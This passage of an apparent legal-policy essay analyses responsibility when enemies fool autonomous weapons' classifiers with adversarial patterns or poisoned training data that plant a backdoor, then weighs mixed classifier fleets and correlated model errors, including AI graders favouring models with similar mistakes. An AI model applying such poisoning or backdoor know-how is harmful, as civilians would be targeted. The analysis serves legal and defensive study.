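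A weapon's makers must also not treat a missing emblem as permission to attack. Under the amended annex, published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1996), protective signals do not themselves create the right to protection. A clinic that can't afford the equipment has the same right to protection as one that can, and Swissinfo reports that the cost is not yet known. Most people a classifier might mistake for fighters are ordinary civilians, who would have no emblem.

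## Who answers when an enemy tricks a weapon into killing civilians

An enemy can fake a medical convoy to make a weapon hold fire, but it can also trick a weapon into shooting. Suppose an army occupies a town and guards the road out of the market with a sentry gun that fires at anyone its classifier labels as carrying a rifle. The enemy prints 200 shopping bags with a pattern that makes the classifier mistake a bag for a rifle, and a vendor gives them away at the market. When shoppers carry the bags past the gun, it kills 30 people in ten minutes.

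Kwik discusses two similar fictional cases, one with handbags and another, in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), with turtle figurines. In the second, public outrage forces the army to withdraw all its sentry guns, and investigators take weeks to find out that the enemy supplied the figurines.

The enemy designed the bags and the deployer chose the gun, so both contributed to the deaths. But IHL places most of its detailed duties on whoever carries out an attack. The attacker has to verify the target, weigh the expected civilian harm and try to reduce it. If each side can plausibly call the other the attacker, both may neglect these duties. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and giving away a bag isn't violent in itself. However, lawyers widely accept that a cyber operation is an attack if those who launch it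 can expect it to kill or injure people, even though it consists only of code. Kwik applies the same reasoning to misleading patterns.

### Kwik's five strategies

Kwik classifies tricks by what an enemy wants from them and what harm the enemy can foresee. The table applies his five strategies to the market.

| The enemy's aim | Example | Is the enemy the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the weapon on its owner's forces | A pattern makes the gun fire at the deployer's own patrol | Yes |
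| Turn the weapon on civilians | The enemy wants shoppers to die so that outrage forces the deployer to withdraw its guns | Yes |
| Cause any false alarm | The enemy hangs patterned cloth around the square so that the gun wastes its fire while fighters cross the road | Yes, if it could reasonably foresee the harm |
| Hide | Fighters wear a pattern that the gun fails to detect | Usually not |
| Make the weapon less accurate in general | The enemy tampers with training data so that the gun makes more mistakes of every kind | Yes, if it could reasonably foresee the harm |

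The enemy can be the attacker without breaking the law. The deployer's soldiers are lawful targets, so the enemy may turn the gun on a patrol, but it has to take the same care as it would with its own gun. It might have to wait until the market closes, or give up the plan if too many shoppers would die. Turning the gun on the shoppers is unlawful whatever the enemy gains, and may be a war crime.

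It is harder to say whether a trick that hides targets from the gun is an attack. One could argue that it is if it seriously weakens the deployer's operations, even though the gun fires less. Kwik points out that the answer matters little, because such a trick adds little danger for civilians.

For general tampering, whether the enemy is responsible for civilian deaths depends on how much it can foresee. Suppose the enemy makes a weapon quicker to fire, but the deployer won't use that weapon until next month and hasn't decided where. Kwik thinks it would be unreasonable to expect the enemy to weigh civilian deaths in a situation it can't foresee. But if the enemy tampers with a convoy's defensive gun so that it is less accurate in towns, the enemy can expect the gun to shoot civilians there.

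Some tricks may have results that neither side can foresee. For example, an enemy could slip its own drones into a swarm to send false messages to the others, and the swarm's response would emerge from many small interactions. Kwik accepts that his framework may give no definite answer in such a case.

The market case also shows that an enemy's stated aim can be misleading. An enemy that gives the bags only to shoppers has chosen civilians as its decoys, and it knows that everyone the gun shoots because of the bags will be a civilian. It may still say it only wanted to draw fire away from its fighters and didn't care what the gun hit. That claim is more believable if the enemy hangs cloth on fences and walls, where many of the shots will hit nobody.

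### Seized weapons and parries

Under the *Oslo Manual* of 2020, a non-binding statement of the law by an international group of experts, hackers who take over an enemy's weapon become responsible for its use "in accordance with the degree and the duration of the control exercised". If enemy hackers had seized the sentry gun and fired it themselves, they would clearly be the attackers. The bags give the enemy less control, because the gun still follows the deployer's instructions, although it acts on a false label.

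The manual's commentary also covers partial control, and Kwik starts from there. Responsibility passes to people with partial control if they knowingly or intentionally direct the weapon at a target or category of targets of their choice, or if they intend it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If they only foresee that it will strike indiscriminately, they may have violated the general duty to take constant care to spare civilians, but the manual implies that the deployer remains the attacker.

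William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, has a different concept for partial interference, the "parry." In *Highly Automated and Autonomous Technologies* (2018), he says a defender parries by redirecting violence away from its intended object, as a fencer knocks a blade aside. By Kwik's account, a defender who parries doesn't become the attacker, because the defender isn't steering the weapon in order to use it. Boothby distinguishes parrying from cases where the defender effectively decides what the weapon will hit.

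| Version of the case | Kwik | *Oslo Manual*, by analogy | Boothby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags given to shoppers to get them killed | Enemy is the attacker | Enemy | Enemy |
| Cloth hung to draw fire, with some shoppers' deaths foreseen but not intended | Enemy | Deployer | Deployer |
| Tampering whose effects nobody could foresee | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

The three approaches disagree only about the cloth. Suppose the enemy expects the cloth to get two shoppers killed and to save several of its own fighters. If the enemy is the attacker, it has to judge whether those two deaths would be excessive and look for ways to avoid them. If the enemy isn't the attacker, it still owes constant care, and it may not use a trick that will obviously make the gun fire wildly in a crowded street. But the proportionality rule doesn't apply, so the enemy doesn't have to weigh the two deaths against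 its fighters' safety.

Kwik makes the enemy responsible because even a careful deployer may be unable to notice a pattern before the gun reacts to it. In that case, only the enemy can take precautions against the deaths. But Kwik's rule may cover too much. The crew of a jammer that sends an incoming missile off course over enemy-held territory can also foresee that the missile may hit someone, and has only seconds to act. Boothby's concept suits this crew, who are responding to violence that someone else began, but is less suited to the enemy with the cloth, who has days to plan and can choose the place and time.

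In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), Boothby still leaned towards his earlier view. Someone who takes complete control of a weapon and uses it against the other side has probably become the attacker, but after "mere deflection" the attacker is still the state that fired. Boothby calls these thoughts preliminary and expects many cases between the two to be difficult. He hopes a new research project led by Kwik will clarify them.

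### Whose civilians the weapon hits

The words "against the adversary" add a further limit. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a legal exercise on the website of a cyber defence centre in Tallinn, describes a state that hacks an incoming missile. If the state knowingly sends the missile into a neighbourhood under the other side's control, it has carried out an attack, even if its purpose was to protect its own people. This supports Kwik's view that an enemy can be the attacker without wanting anyone to die. But if the state sends the missile into a neighbourhood under its own control, it hasn't carried out an attack, because it hasn't directed violence against the adversary.

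The shoppers in the occupied town live under the deployer's control, so the enemy who gives them the bags would be the attacker. If the enemy still governs the town and gives the bags to its own people, knowing that the deployer's drones are overhead, then on this reading it has attacked nobody. Human rights law would still forbid it to kill its own people this way. Tsvetelina van Benthem, in *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021), likewise treats a missile sent back at the adversary as an attack, and turns partly to human rights law when the missile threatens people under the defender's control.

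The distinction follows the treaty's wording but matters little morally, because the shoppers face the same danger in both towns. If anything, a government that gets its own people killed to embarrass its opponent has also betrayed them.

### What the deployer still owes

Even if the enemy is the attacker, the deployer still has duties, because under Article 51(8) of the protocol one side's violations don't release the other from its obligations towards civilians. Once the deployer's intelligence service learns about the bags, the deployer can't leave the gun running and blame the enemy.

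Before using the gun, the deployer has to make it as robust against known tricks as is feasible, though no current defence makes a classifier immune. In 2017, researchers described the turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle, so an army that buys a rifle detector today should test it on patterned objects. Kwik reports that Boothby argues the protocol's rules on attacks imply a duty to protect weapons against known kinds of interference. CCDCOE argues for a similar duty to secure missiles against hackers, but concedes that states have not explicitly endorsed it.

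The deployer also has to monitor the gun and intervene if it becomes dangerous. Kwik says that a commander may normally rely on the official weapon review, but has to watch for signs that someone has compromised the weapon. Shooting three people with the same kind of bag within a minute is such a sign if the gun has never before mistaken a villager for a fighter. The commander should then stop the gun and warn other units that use the same classifier.

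This duty creates a dilemma, because the enemy may want the deployer to lose confidence in the gun. If one incident required the deployer to retire every sentry gun, the enemy would have even more reason to use the trick. But the deployer can suspend automatic firing without abandoning its posts. Until it understands what went wrong, it could move the guns away from places where civilians gather or require a soldier to approve each shot.

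Kwik holds the deployer responsible only for tricks it could foresee and identify. If the deployer tested the gun carefully and the enemy used a completely new pattern, the deployer has probably not violated its duties when the gun fires its first shots, but its conduct becomes harder to defend the longer it lets the gun keep firing.

### Whether the enemy's wrong cancels the deployer's

The deployer might argue that the blame shifts to the enemy, who freely chose to have the shoppers killed, while the deployer only left a weakness that the enemy exploited. People likewise blame a burglar rather than a homeowner who forgot to lock the door.

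The comparison fails because an unlocked house mainly endangers its owner, whereas the gun endangers people who never agreed to have it there. A closer comparison is *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Officers in charge of young offenders on an island went to bed and left them unsupervised, and the boys damaged a yacht while trying to escape. Britain's highest court held that the government could be liable, even though the boys had acted deliberately. Preventing such acts was part of the officers' job. Similarly, if the deployer has a duty to protect its gun against tricks, an enemy's trick is not a complete excuse.

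Blame also depends on how easily the deployer could have seen through the trick. Kwik gives the example of a tank crew that hears a voice on the radio ordering it to attack friendly forces. If the crew obeyed and killed a soldier and several people at a market, we would blame the crew for its stupidity, not the enemy for failing to take precautions. The bags are different because nobody in the deployer's army could tell by looking at them what they would do. But suppose the gun needs a soldier's approval and shows the soldier an image of a woman with a shopping bag. If the soldier has time to look and still approves the shot because the screen displays "rifle", much of the fault is the soldier's.

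CCDCOE considers a harder case, in which one state carelessly aims a missile at a civilian neighbourhood, thinking it is a military target. The other state, unaware of the mistake, hacks the missile and moves its point of impact slightly within the same neighbourhood so that it can accuse the first state of a war crime. CCDCOE reasons that the hack, not the careless aim, caused the deaths. If failing to take precautions is a violation only when it leads to harm, the first state can't be held responsible for that failure.

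This result is hard to accept, because the first state was just as careless as it would have been without the hack. The result also doesn't apply to the market case. The hacked missile would have killed civilians anyway, so the hack replaced one cause of death with another. The bags, however, were dangerous only because the gun had a weakness. If the deployer could have removed that weakness and didn't, its carelessness helped cause the deaths, even under CCDCOE's test.

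### Responsibility is not a fixed sum

In another argument, responsibility is a fixed sum, so any share the deployer bears reduces the enemy's. Each side would then have a reason to exaggerate the other's part, and criticising the deployer would look like excusing the enemy.

In the example, the gun kills three people a minute for ten minutes. Suppose an attentive operator would have switched it off after two minutes, when six people were dead. The enemy is responsible for all 30 deaths, because it planned them. The deployer is also responsible for the last 24, because it should have prevented them. The two figures add up to more than 30 because two people can each be fully responsible for the same death, as when one hires the other to commit a murder.

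The families should recover their losses only once. The fairest arrangement would let them claim full compensation from either side for any death that both should have prevented, and leave the two sides to settle their shares between themselves. This would help the families at the market if the enemy were a rebel group with no money or a state that refused to pay. The UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility contain a similar principle for several states that commit the same wrongful act. Each is responsible, but the injured state can't recover more than its total loss. These rules still apply when a state uses AI (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026).

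The *Oslo Manual* is less helpful to victims when two sides struggle for control of a weapon and it crashes into civilians, because its commentary says that it may be impossible to attribute responsibility to either side. CCDCOE reaches a better result by considering what each side could predict. A state that predictably put its own civilians in greater danger by hacking the missile bears at least some responsibility, even if nobody can establish who controlled it in the last second.

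### Human shields and flying bombs

An army that stores weapons in an inhabited apartment block uses the residents as human shields. The opponent must still count those residents when it decides whether an attack would be proportionate, even though someone else put them in danger. Likewise, the deployer can't ignore the shoppers at the market because the enemy committed a crime there.

But the two cases differ in what the shooter knows. An army facing human shields usually knows they are there and can choose not to fire. The deployer at the market may have no such choice before the gun kills people, so its fault is smaller unless it had a warning. The deceiver's fault is greater, because a plan to cause outrage with the bags succeeds only if shoppers die, while the side that uses shields benefits most if its opponent holds fire and everyone survives.

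Kwik compares tricks that cause false alarms with a British deception in the Second World War. In his account, false intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Burri (2016), in *London under attack*, gives a more complicated history. In June 1944, Germany began bombarding London with V-weapons, the first guided missiles, and asked its spies there, many of whom were working for Britain, to report where the weapons landed. The Germans were probably aiming at Charing Cross station in central London, but the average point of impact was about four miles to the south-east, in Dulwich.

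Sir Samuel Findlater Stewart, who chaired the committee on home defence, proposed that the double agents report selected impacts so that the missiles seemed to be flying too far. The Germans would then shorten the range, moving the average point of impact about six miles further south-east. Officials estimated that this would save 1,600 lives a month compared with convincing the Germans that they were on target, and 2,200 compared with giving them accurate reports. The military chiefs supported the plan but, by this account, ministers rejected it because they didn't want to authorise heavier casualties in parts of south London. They asked the deception authorities to confuse the Germans instead.

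Burri (2020), in *Why moral theorizing needs real cases*, thinks the ministers were right to worry about treating citizens unequally but gave this worry too much weight. Confusing the Germans would also have left citizens unequally protected, and would only have made it harder to predict who would suffer most. Burri concludes that redirection could have been part of a morally optimal response.

Findlater Stewart's plan and the market trick both expose people to a danger they would otherwise have avoided. But the missiles were already falling on civilians, and the plan would have reduced the deaths, whereas the enemy with the bags creates a danger where there was none. A closer parallel to the plan would be an enemy that sees a drone about to hit a crowded station by mistake and uses a pattern to divert it into a quiet street. If the enemy expects this to reduce the deaths from fifty to two,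 Burri's reasoning supports diverting the drone, even though someone in the street may die because of it.

The German case also shows why the deceiver's responsibility doesn't always reduce the shooter's. Germany was bombing civilians on purpose, so it would have been fully responsible for every death in south London, wherever British agents had led it to aim. A deployer that took every feasible precaution with its sentry gun is in a different position.

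### Known tricks and weapons that nobody can recall

The deployer's share of the fault depends on whether it knew about the trick and whether it could stop the weapon. In the versions where it couldn't, armed drones that nobody can contact after launch replace the sentry gun. The enemy is fully responsible in all four versions in the table.

| | The deployer can stop the weapon | Nobody can stop the weapon |
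|---|---|---|
| The deployer knew of the trick | At fault if it left a weakness it could have fixed, and for deaths after it should have stopped the gun | Most at fault, because it released a weapon that it knew an enemy could misdirect and nobody could stop |
| The trick was new | At fault only for deaths after it should have stopped the gun | Not at fault for missing the trick, but perhaps for using such a weapon near a market |

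An enemy can use a new version of a familiar kind of trick. The deployer can't test every pattern that might fool the weapon, but it can choose where to put the gun and what the gun may fire at without approval. A deployer that points a gun at a market road and lets it fire automatically when it detects a rifle is relying on nobody finding a pattern that fools the detector.

Whether the drones can be recalled also affects the enemy's responsibility. If the enemy knows they can't be recalled, it can foresee that they will keep attacking until they run out of ammunition. It then can't claim that the number of deaths surprised it, even if it planned to trigger only a brief false alarm.

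A trick also stops being new once the enemy has used it, so the deployer would have a much weaker excuse if the same bags appeared in the next town a week later.

### Poisoned data and the people in between

The enemy could also prepare the trick years earlier by poisoning the training data. Suppose it adds photographs of red shopping bags, labelled "rifle", to a public collection of images. A company downloads the collection without checking it, trains the gun's classifier on it and sells the gun to the deployer. Two years later, the enemy hands out red bags at the market so that the gun will mistake civilians carrying them for people with rifles.

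On Kwik's view, adding the photographs would probably not be an attack at the time, because the enemy couldn't yet foresee who would use the classifier or where. Handing out the red bags would be an attack, because they trigger a backdoor that gives the enemy so much control over the time and place of the deaths that they are hardly an accident. If the enemy handed out no bags and waited for the gun to misfire, it would be harder to call the enemy the attacker.

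The long delay gives the deployer more chances to find the tampering. Kwik thinks a deployer that recklessly approves a model built from unsafe data is more likely to have broken its duties than one that took every reasonable step and still missed a sophisticated backdoor. The company's fault depends on what it knew and what it told the buyer. If it warned the army that nobody had checked the images, the army accepted the risk, but if it falsely said it had checked them, it misled the one customer who might have caught the problem. A data supplier who knew that the labels were false and knew their purpose took part in the enemy's plan.

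Intermediaries can also be innocent. The vendor at the market may have thought the bags were an advertisement, and the printer may have received only a picture file. Someone with no military purpose might also poison a dataset. Kwik mentions a racist who, out of hatred, makes a weapon attack a minority, but he leaves such people out of his framework, which covers armed forces seeking a military advantage.

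### Proof and mutual accusation

Kwik's framework depends on what the enemy wanted and foresaw, which is hard to prove. He suggests inferring it from the technical evidence, as criminal courts infer intent from conduct. If the system labels the bags "rifle" from every angle, someone probably designed them to be mislabelled. But the enemy can remove a pattern after it has worked, and armies keep evidence about their weapons secret.

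The deployer is usually the only party able to examine what went wrong, but it has a reason to blame an enemy trick, because killing 30 people through an ordinary flaw is more embarrassing than being fooled by a clever enemy. A classifier can mistake a bag for a rifle without enemy interference. Investigators could test the deployer's claim by showing the classifier one of the patterned bags and a plain bag of the same size and shape. If it labels both as rifles, the pattern wasn't needed. They would need a surviving bag and the gun's software. Kwik urges deployers to keep proper records and analyse incidents, but the test would be convincing only if outsiders could repeat it.

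Incidents with diverted drones in 2026 showed how disputes over responsibility develop. On May 7, three drones entered Latvia from Russia, and one exploded at an oil storage site. Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted Ukrainian drones. According to Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*, it remained doubtful whether Russia had intended this. Jamming may instead have forced a drone to rely on its own recognition software, which then mistook the Latvian site for a Russian one. This explanation is speculative, but if it is correct, both sides helped cause an error that neither wanted.

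On May 29, a drone hit an apartment building in Galați, Romania, and injured two people. Tsvetelina van Benthem and Michael Schmitt describe the reactions in Just Security's *Drones Over Europe*. Romania's president identified the drone as Russian and suggested that Ukrainian air defences had probably hit it and changed its course. Vladimir Putin refused to accept responsibility and suggested that it might have been Ukrainian. In 2022, after a Ukrainian air defence missile fell in Poland, NATO's secretary general said that this was not Ukraine's fault and that Russia was responsible because of its attacks. He blamed the state that started the war rather than the one whose missile fell, but knowing who started a war doesn't establish who was careless with a particular weapon.

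Some rules don't require proof of intent. Just Security's analysis of the Baltic incidents concludes that Russia violated Latvia's sovereignty whether or not it meant to divert the drones. Compensation could work the same way. Under the strict liability that Crootof proposes, the deployer would pay the families at the market without waiting for proof of the enemy's intent. It could then try to recover the money from the enemy, which would give it a reason to preserve the evidence.

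A criminal court can't avoid the question of intent so easily. Boothby asks who the perpetrator would be if one side's AI selected a target and the other side's automatic defences interfered with the AI, causing it to attack civilians. He leaves open whether criminal law could sensibly apply. Perhaps nobody on either side would have known about the civilians until they were dead. A court could then examine only the earlier decisions to switch on the two systems.

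## Mixed fleets and independent checks

A classifier's mistake, whether caused by an enemy's trick or an ordinary flaw, does the most damage when every weapon runs the same software. The obvious remedy is design diversity, using independently built systems so that they don't all fail on the same input. An army can install different classifiers in different drones, or put two in every drone and let the drone attack only when they agree. These measures protect civilians in different ways, and both work less well if the classifiers make the same mistakes.

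### Different classifiers in different drones

In the earlier example, a flaw had a one-in-1,000 chance of making all 1,000 drones in a fleet err. Suppose the army instead divides the fleet into four groups of 250, each with its own classifier and its own one-in-1,000 chance that the whole group errs. The expected number of errors is still 1, but the standard deviation falls from 31.6 to 15.8. A mass failure is about four times as likely, but it involves 250 drones instead of 1,000.

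A mixed fleet makes deaths less clustered but does not reduce their average number. It can raise the average, because an army that already uses its best classifier everywhere can only add worse ones. If the other three classifiers err twice as often as the best, the expected number of errors rises from 1 to 1.75. Accepting more wrongful attacks to make disasters smaller is hard to justify unless a large disaster would do much additional harm, such as provoking reprisals.

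The stronger argument for a mixed fleet is that it makes a recall easier. A commander who finds a flaw in the army's only type of drone must either keep using it or ground the whole fleet. With four types, the commander can ground the 250 flawed drones and keep the other 750 flying. That leaves less reason to delay a recall, and a quicker recall reduces the expected number of deaths.

### Two classifiers that must agree

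An agreement rule changes the error rate itself. The table uses the earlier example of a road with 50 military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, where one classifier with a low threshold attacked 45 trucks and 50 civilian vehicles. The other classifiers are as accurate as that one.

| Rule for attacking | Trucks hit | Civilian vehicles hit |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier, low threshold | 45 | 50 |
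| One classifier, high threshold | 30 | 5 |
| Two must agree, independent errors | 40 or 41 | 2 or 3 |
| Two must agree, errors correlated at 0.5 | about 43 | about 26 |
| Two of three must agree, independent errors | about 49 | about 7 |

If the errors are independent, requiring two classifiers to agree wrongly flags fewer civilian vehicles and misses fewer trucks than raising a single classifier's threshold. Each classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian vehicles, so both flag only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent. Requiring agreement misses a few more trucks than using one classifier at its original threshold, because a truck escapes if either classifier misses it. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both classifiers still flag about half of the civilian vehicles that one would wrongly flag alone.

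The drone needs a default action for when its classifiers disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, a 1986 paper by Knight and Leveson, describes a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. The natural equivalent for a drone hunting trucks is to hold fire. Holding fire is less obviously safe for a naval gun facing a missile, because the crew may die if the gun doesn't fire.

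Whether to hold fire by default when two classifiers disagree depends on how often the disputed objects are real targets. *From Seeing to Reporting* shows that if a false detection and a missed target are equally bad, discarding detections that a second model doesn't confirm helps only when fewer than half of them are real. For someone who thinks a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed truck, that threshold rises to 90 percent. In the example with independent errors, the second classifier rejects 52 of the first one's 95 targets, and only four or five of those 52 are trucks, so holding fire is clearly right.

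### Why separately built systems fail together

In the 1970s, software engineers proposed having several teams write the same program and choosing the output by vote, hoping that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed mathematically why the teams' mistakes are usually related, even if the teams never communicate.

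Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. For a weapon, *x* might be a scene without any lawful target, and failing would mean attacking. Two separately built versions both fail on that particular scene with probability θ(*x*)². The chance that both fail on a random scene is the average of this over all scenes. By the definition of variance, that average is:

E[θ²] = *p*² + Var(θ)

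Here *p* is the average failure rate of a single version, and *p*² would be the joint failure rate if failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every scene is equally difficult. Otherwise the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose 2 percent of scenes are hard, with θ = 0.5, and no version ever fails on the rest. Each version fails on 0.02 × 0.5 = 1 percent of scenes. Two versions both fail on 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.5 percent, which is fifty times the 0.01 percent expected if their failures were independent. If one version has failed, the scene must be hard, so the other has a 50 percent chance of failing too. Adding a third version and requiring all three to agree only halves the joint failure rate, to 0.25 percent.

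Majority voting can do worse than a single version on the hardest scenes. If 60 percent of versions fail on a scene, a majority of three will fail 64.8 percent of the time and a majority of five about 68 percent. As Eckhardt and Lee point out, adding versions then makes the system less reliable on those scenes. If a fleet votes to attack a strange-looking ambulance, the vote could increase confidence in the decision without making it more accurate.

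Deliberately different methods can help. In the model of Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, two development methods, A and B, each have their own difficulty function. The joint failure rate is:

E[θ_A θ_B] = *p*_A *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same scenes tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if scenes that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose each method finds 2 percent of scenes hard, again with a 50 percent failure rate on those scenes. If both methods find the same scenes hard, the joint failure rate is 0.5 percent, as before. If only half of each method's hard scenes are also hard for the other, it falls to 0.25 percent. If none are, the two methods never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent.

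Engineers can't assume they will get such a favourable pair. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this research, reports one experiment with a negative correlation but calls it rather contrived. It also warns that a second method may differ usefully from the first and still be so unreliable that the pair does worse than two versions built with the better method.

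### The 27 missile-defence programs

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the specification for a simple missile-defence program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students wrote 27 versions without discussing the project among themselves. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a carefully checked 28th program.

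Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while the paper's statistics imply about 126 such tests if failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Using programs from two universities didn't prevent this, because some faults appeared at both. For example, three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of those angles.

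The experiment showed only that programs can't be assumed to fail independently, though it is often cited as evidence against diversity. Littlewood and colleagues report that in simulations using Knight and Leveson's data, which covered every possible trio voting by majority, trios were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, but some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. An army choosing a pair of classifiers would have to test that pair, because it can't infer the pair's performance from the average over all possible pairs.

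### How often AI models share mistakes

Image classifiers seem to follow Eckhardt and Lee's pattern closely. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 networks chosen to differ radically in design and training. At least 10 of the 11 were right on 46 percent of the images in a standard test, and at least 10 were wrong on 11.5 percent. When the researchers removed these very easy and very hard images, the overlap between some networks' errors fell almost to zero. The different designs had produced different judgements mostly on images of middling difficulty.

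The largest recent studies are of language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more in their errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs.

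Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy and counts different wrong answers as disagreement. They compared only models from different developers, so one company's methods can't explain the trend. When they had models grade other models' answers, the graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A second AI system that approves the first one's targets could have the same bias.

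A majority vote can be wrong when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

These results don't carry over directly to a drone's camera, because multiple-choice questions often include one tempting wrong answer and the models have read much of the same text. The closest evidence for vision is *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), which tested 17 models on questions about pictures. The correlation was 0.67 within families of related models and 0.53 between families. By one measure, the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters. On 2.5 percent of the questions in the main test, the vote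 was always wrong even though the best model scored 79 percent. But these models also process language, and none was a small detector built to find trucks. The general mechanism probably applies to weapons, because some scenes will be hard for almost any classifier, but these studies don't show how large the correlation would be.

Asking a second model is still more useful than asking the first one again. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, a cheaper second model caught 61 percent of GPT-6.1's misses, while a second call to GPT-6.1 caught 17 percent. The second model also raised more alarms, so a weapon that used it as a check would hold fire more often.

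### What makes two classifiers alike

Retraining the same design from a new random starting point does little to change a model's errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of language models that grade answers, adding a retrained copy was worth only about a tenth as much as adding an independent grader. Changing the training method has a larger effect. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that image models' errors became less correlated as their training methods diverged, and that combining such models improved accuracy more. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) likewise found that, in an ensemble that detects AI-generated images, diversity was lowest between two versions with the same architecture.

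However, classifiers from different manufacturers may still make the same errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that, contrary to expectation, a checker from another model family did not share fewer errors with the model it checked. The greatest gain came from the combination whose errors overlapped least, regardless of family. A buyer should therefore ask suppliers how often their classifiers fail on the same images, as well as whether different companies made them.

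For weapons, the most serious shared cause of error is likely to be training data, because two companies that use the same public dataset will share its gaps. A shared base model can give both classifiers the same backdoor, and a pattern that fools one may also fool the other.

Testing can make systems more alike too. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. If engineers retrain both classifiers on every mistake they find, the remaining errors will tend to be those their tests never revealed in either one. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set of acceptance tests for a similar reason. An army could give some test images to only one of its suppliers, but withholding them from the other might mean missing a chance to prevent a wrongful attack.

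### Different sensors

Two classifiers that share a camera also share its blind spots. If glare hides the red cross on an ambulance, neither can detect it. A thermal camera or radar gives the second classifier different information. The green tarpaulin might not mislead a classifier that uses thermal images, and an enemy who prints a pattern on cloth would also have to imitate a launcher's heat.

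Aircraft designers use the same principle when they measure speed or altitude with instruments that work in different ways. But Littlewood and colleagues caution that this protects mainly against physical failures of the sensors and doesn't guarantee that the programs interpreting their signals will fail independently. A tractor and a military truck both have hot engines and metal bodies, so a camera, a thermal sensor and a radar could all lead to the same misidentification.

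More sensors also can't distinguish a farmers' pickup from a fighters' pickup. A more independent check would use another kind of evidence, such as a current list of hospitals or a report from someone who knows the village. The check also has to work in the field. In 2003, Patriot crews should have had such evidence from friendly aircraft's identification signals, but the system for receiving them was unreliable.

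### Costs and new weaknesses

Each classifier needs its own training, testing and updates. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to show with 99 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Engineers can show the same recorded images to several classifiers, so four classifiers may not need four times as many images. But if tests show that each of two classifiers fails less than once in 1,000 uses, engineers can't multiply those rates to conclude that both fail together less than once in a million, because that assumes their failures are independent. Showing the joint rate directly, with the same confidence, would take about 4.6 million tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming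 independence at extremely high levels of reliability.

The money for several different systems might be better spent on one good one. Airbus used diverse software in the A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted conversations between software and systems engineers, which help to catch errors in the requirements. Weapons developers face a similar choice. If one team discovers the tarpaulin flaw, it should warn the others, even though this makes their classifiers more alike.

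Writing several versions of a program has become cheaper. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with this approach again now that language models can write the code. Code generation helps less with classifiers, because it can't supply the photographs of enemy launchers needed to train them. Versions written by similar models may also contain similar mistakes.

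A mixed fleet gives an enemy more systems to attack. Suppose an enemy has an independent 20 percent chance of finding a usable trick against each classifier. Against four, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent, though each trick would affect only a quarter of the fleet. The enemy will start with the weakest classifier, and in a fleet of 1,000, the 250 drones using it may be enough to cause a massacre at a market. Each additional supplier also creates another opportunity for poisoning.

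Requiring two classifiers to agree gives civilians more protection from enemy tricks meant to get them killed, because the enemy has to make both classifiers mistake the same shopping bag for a rifle. But it also makes hiding easier, since the enemy can conceal a truck by fooling only one of them. An army that misses many targets this way may drop the requirement, so its commanders should decide beforehand how many misses they will accept.

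### Diversity or staged release

Staged release, which means trying an update on a few drones first, also limits the harm from a shared flaw. The table compares the earlier trial on 5 percent of the drones with a fleet divided equally among four classifiers. In both cases, the flaw would cause 60 wrongful attacks if the whole fleet had it, and engineers correct it after it first appears.

| | Flaw appears during the trial | Flaw appears after full release |
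|---|---|---|
| One classifier, no trial | 60 | 60 |
| One classifier, trial first | 3 | 60 |
| Four classifiers, no trial | 15 | 15 |
| Four classifiers, trial first | about 1 | 15 |

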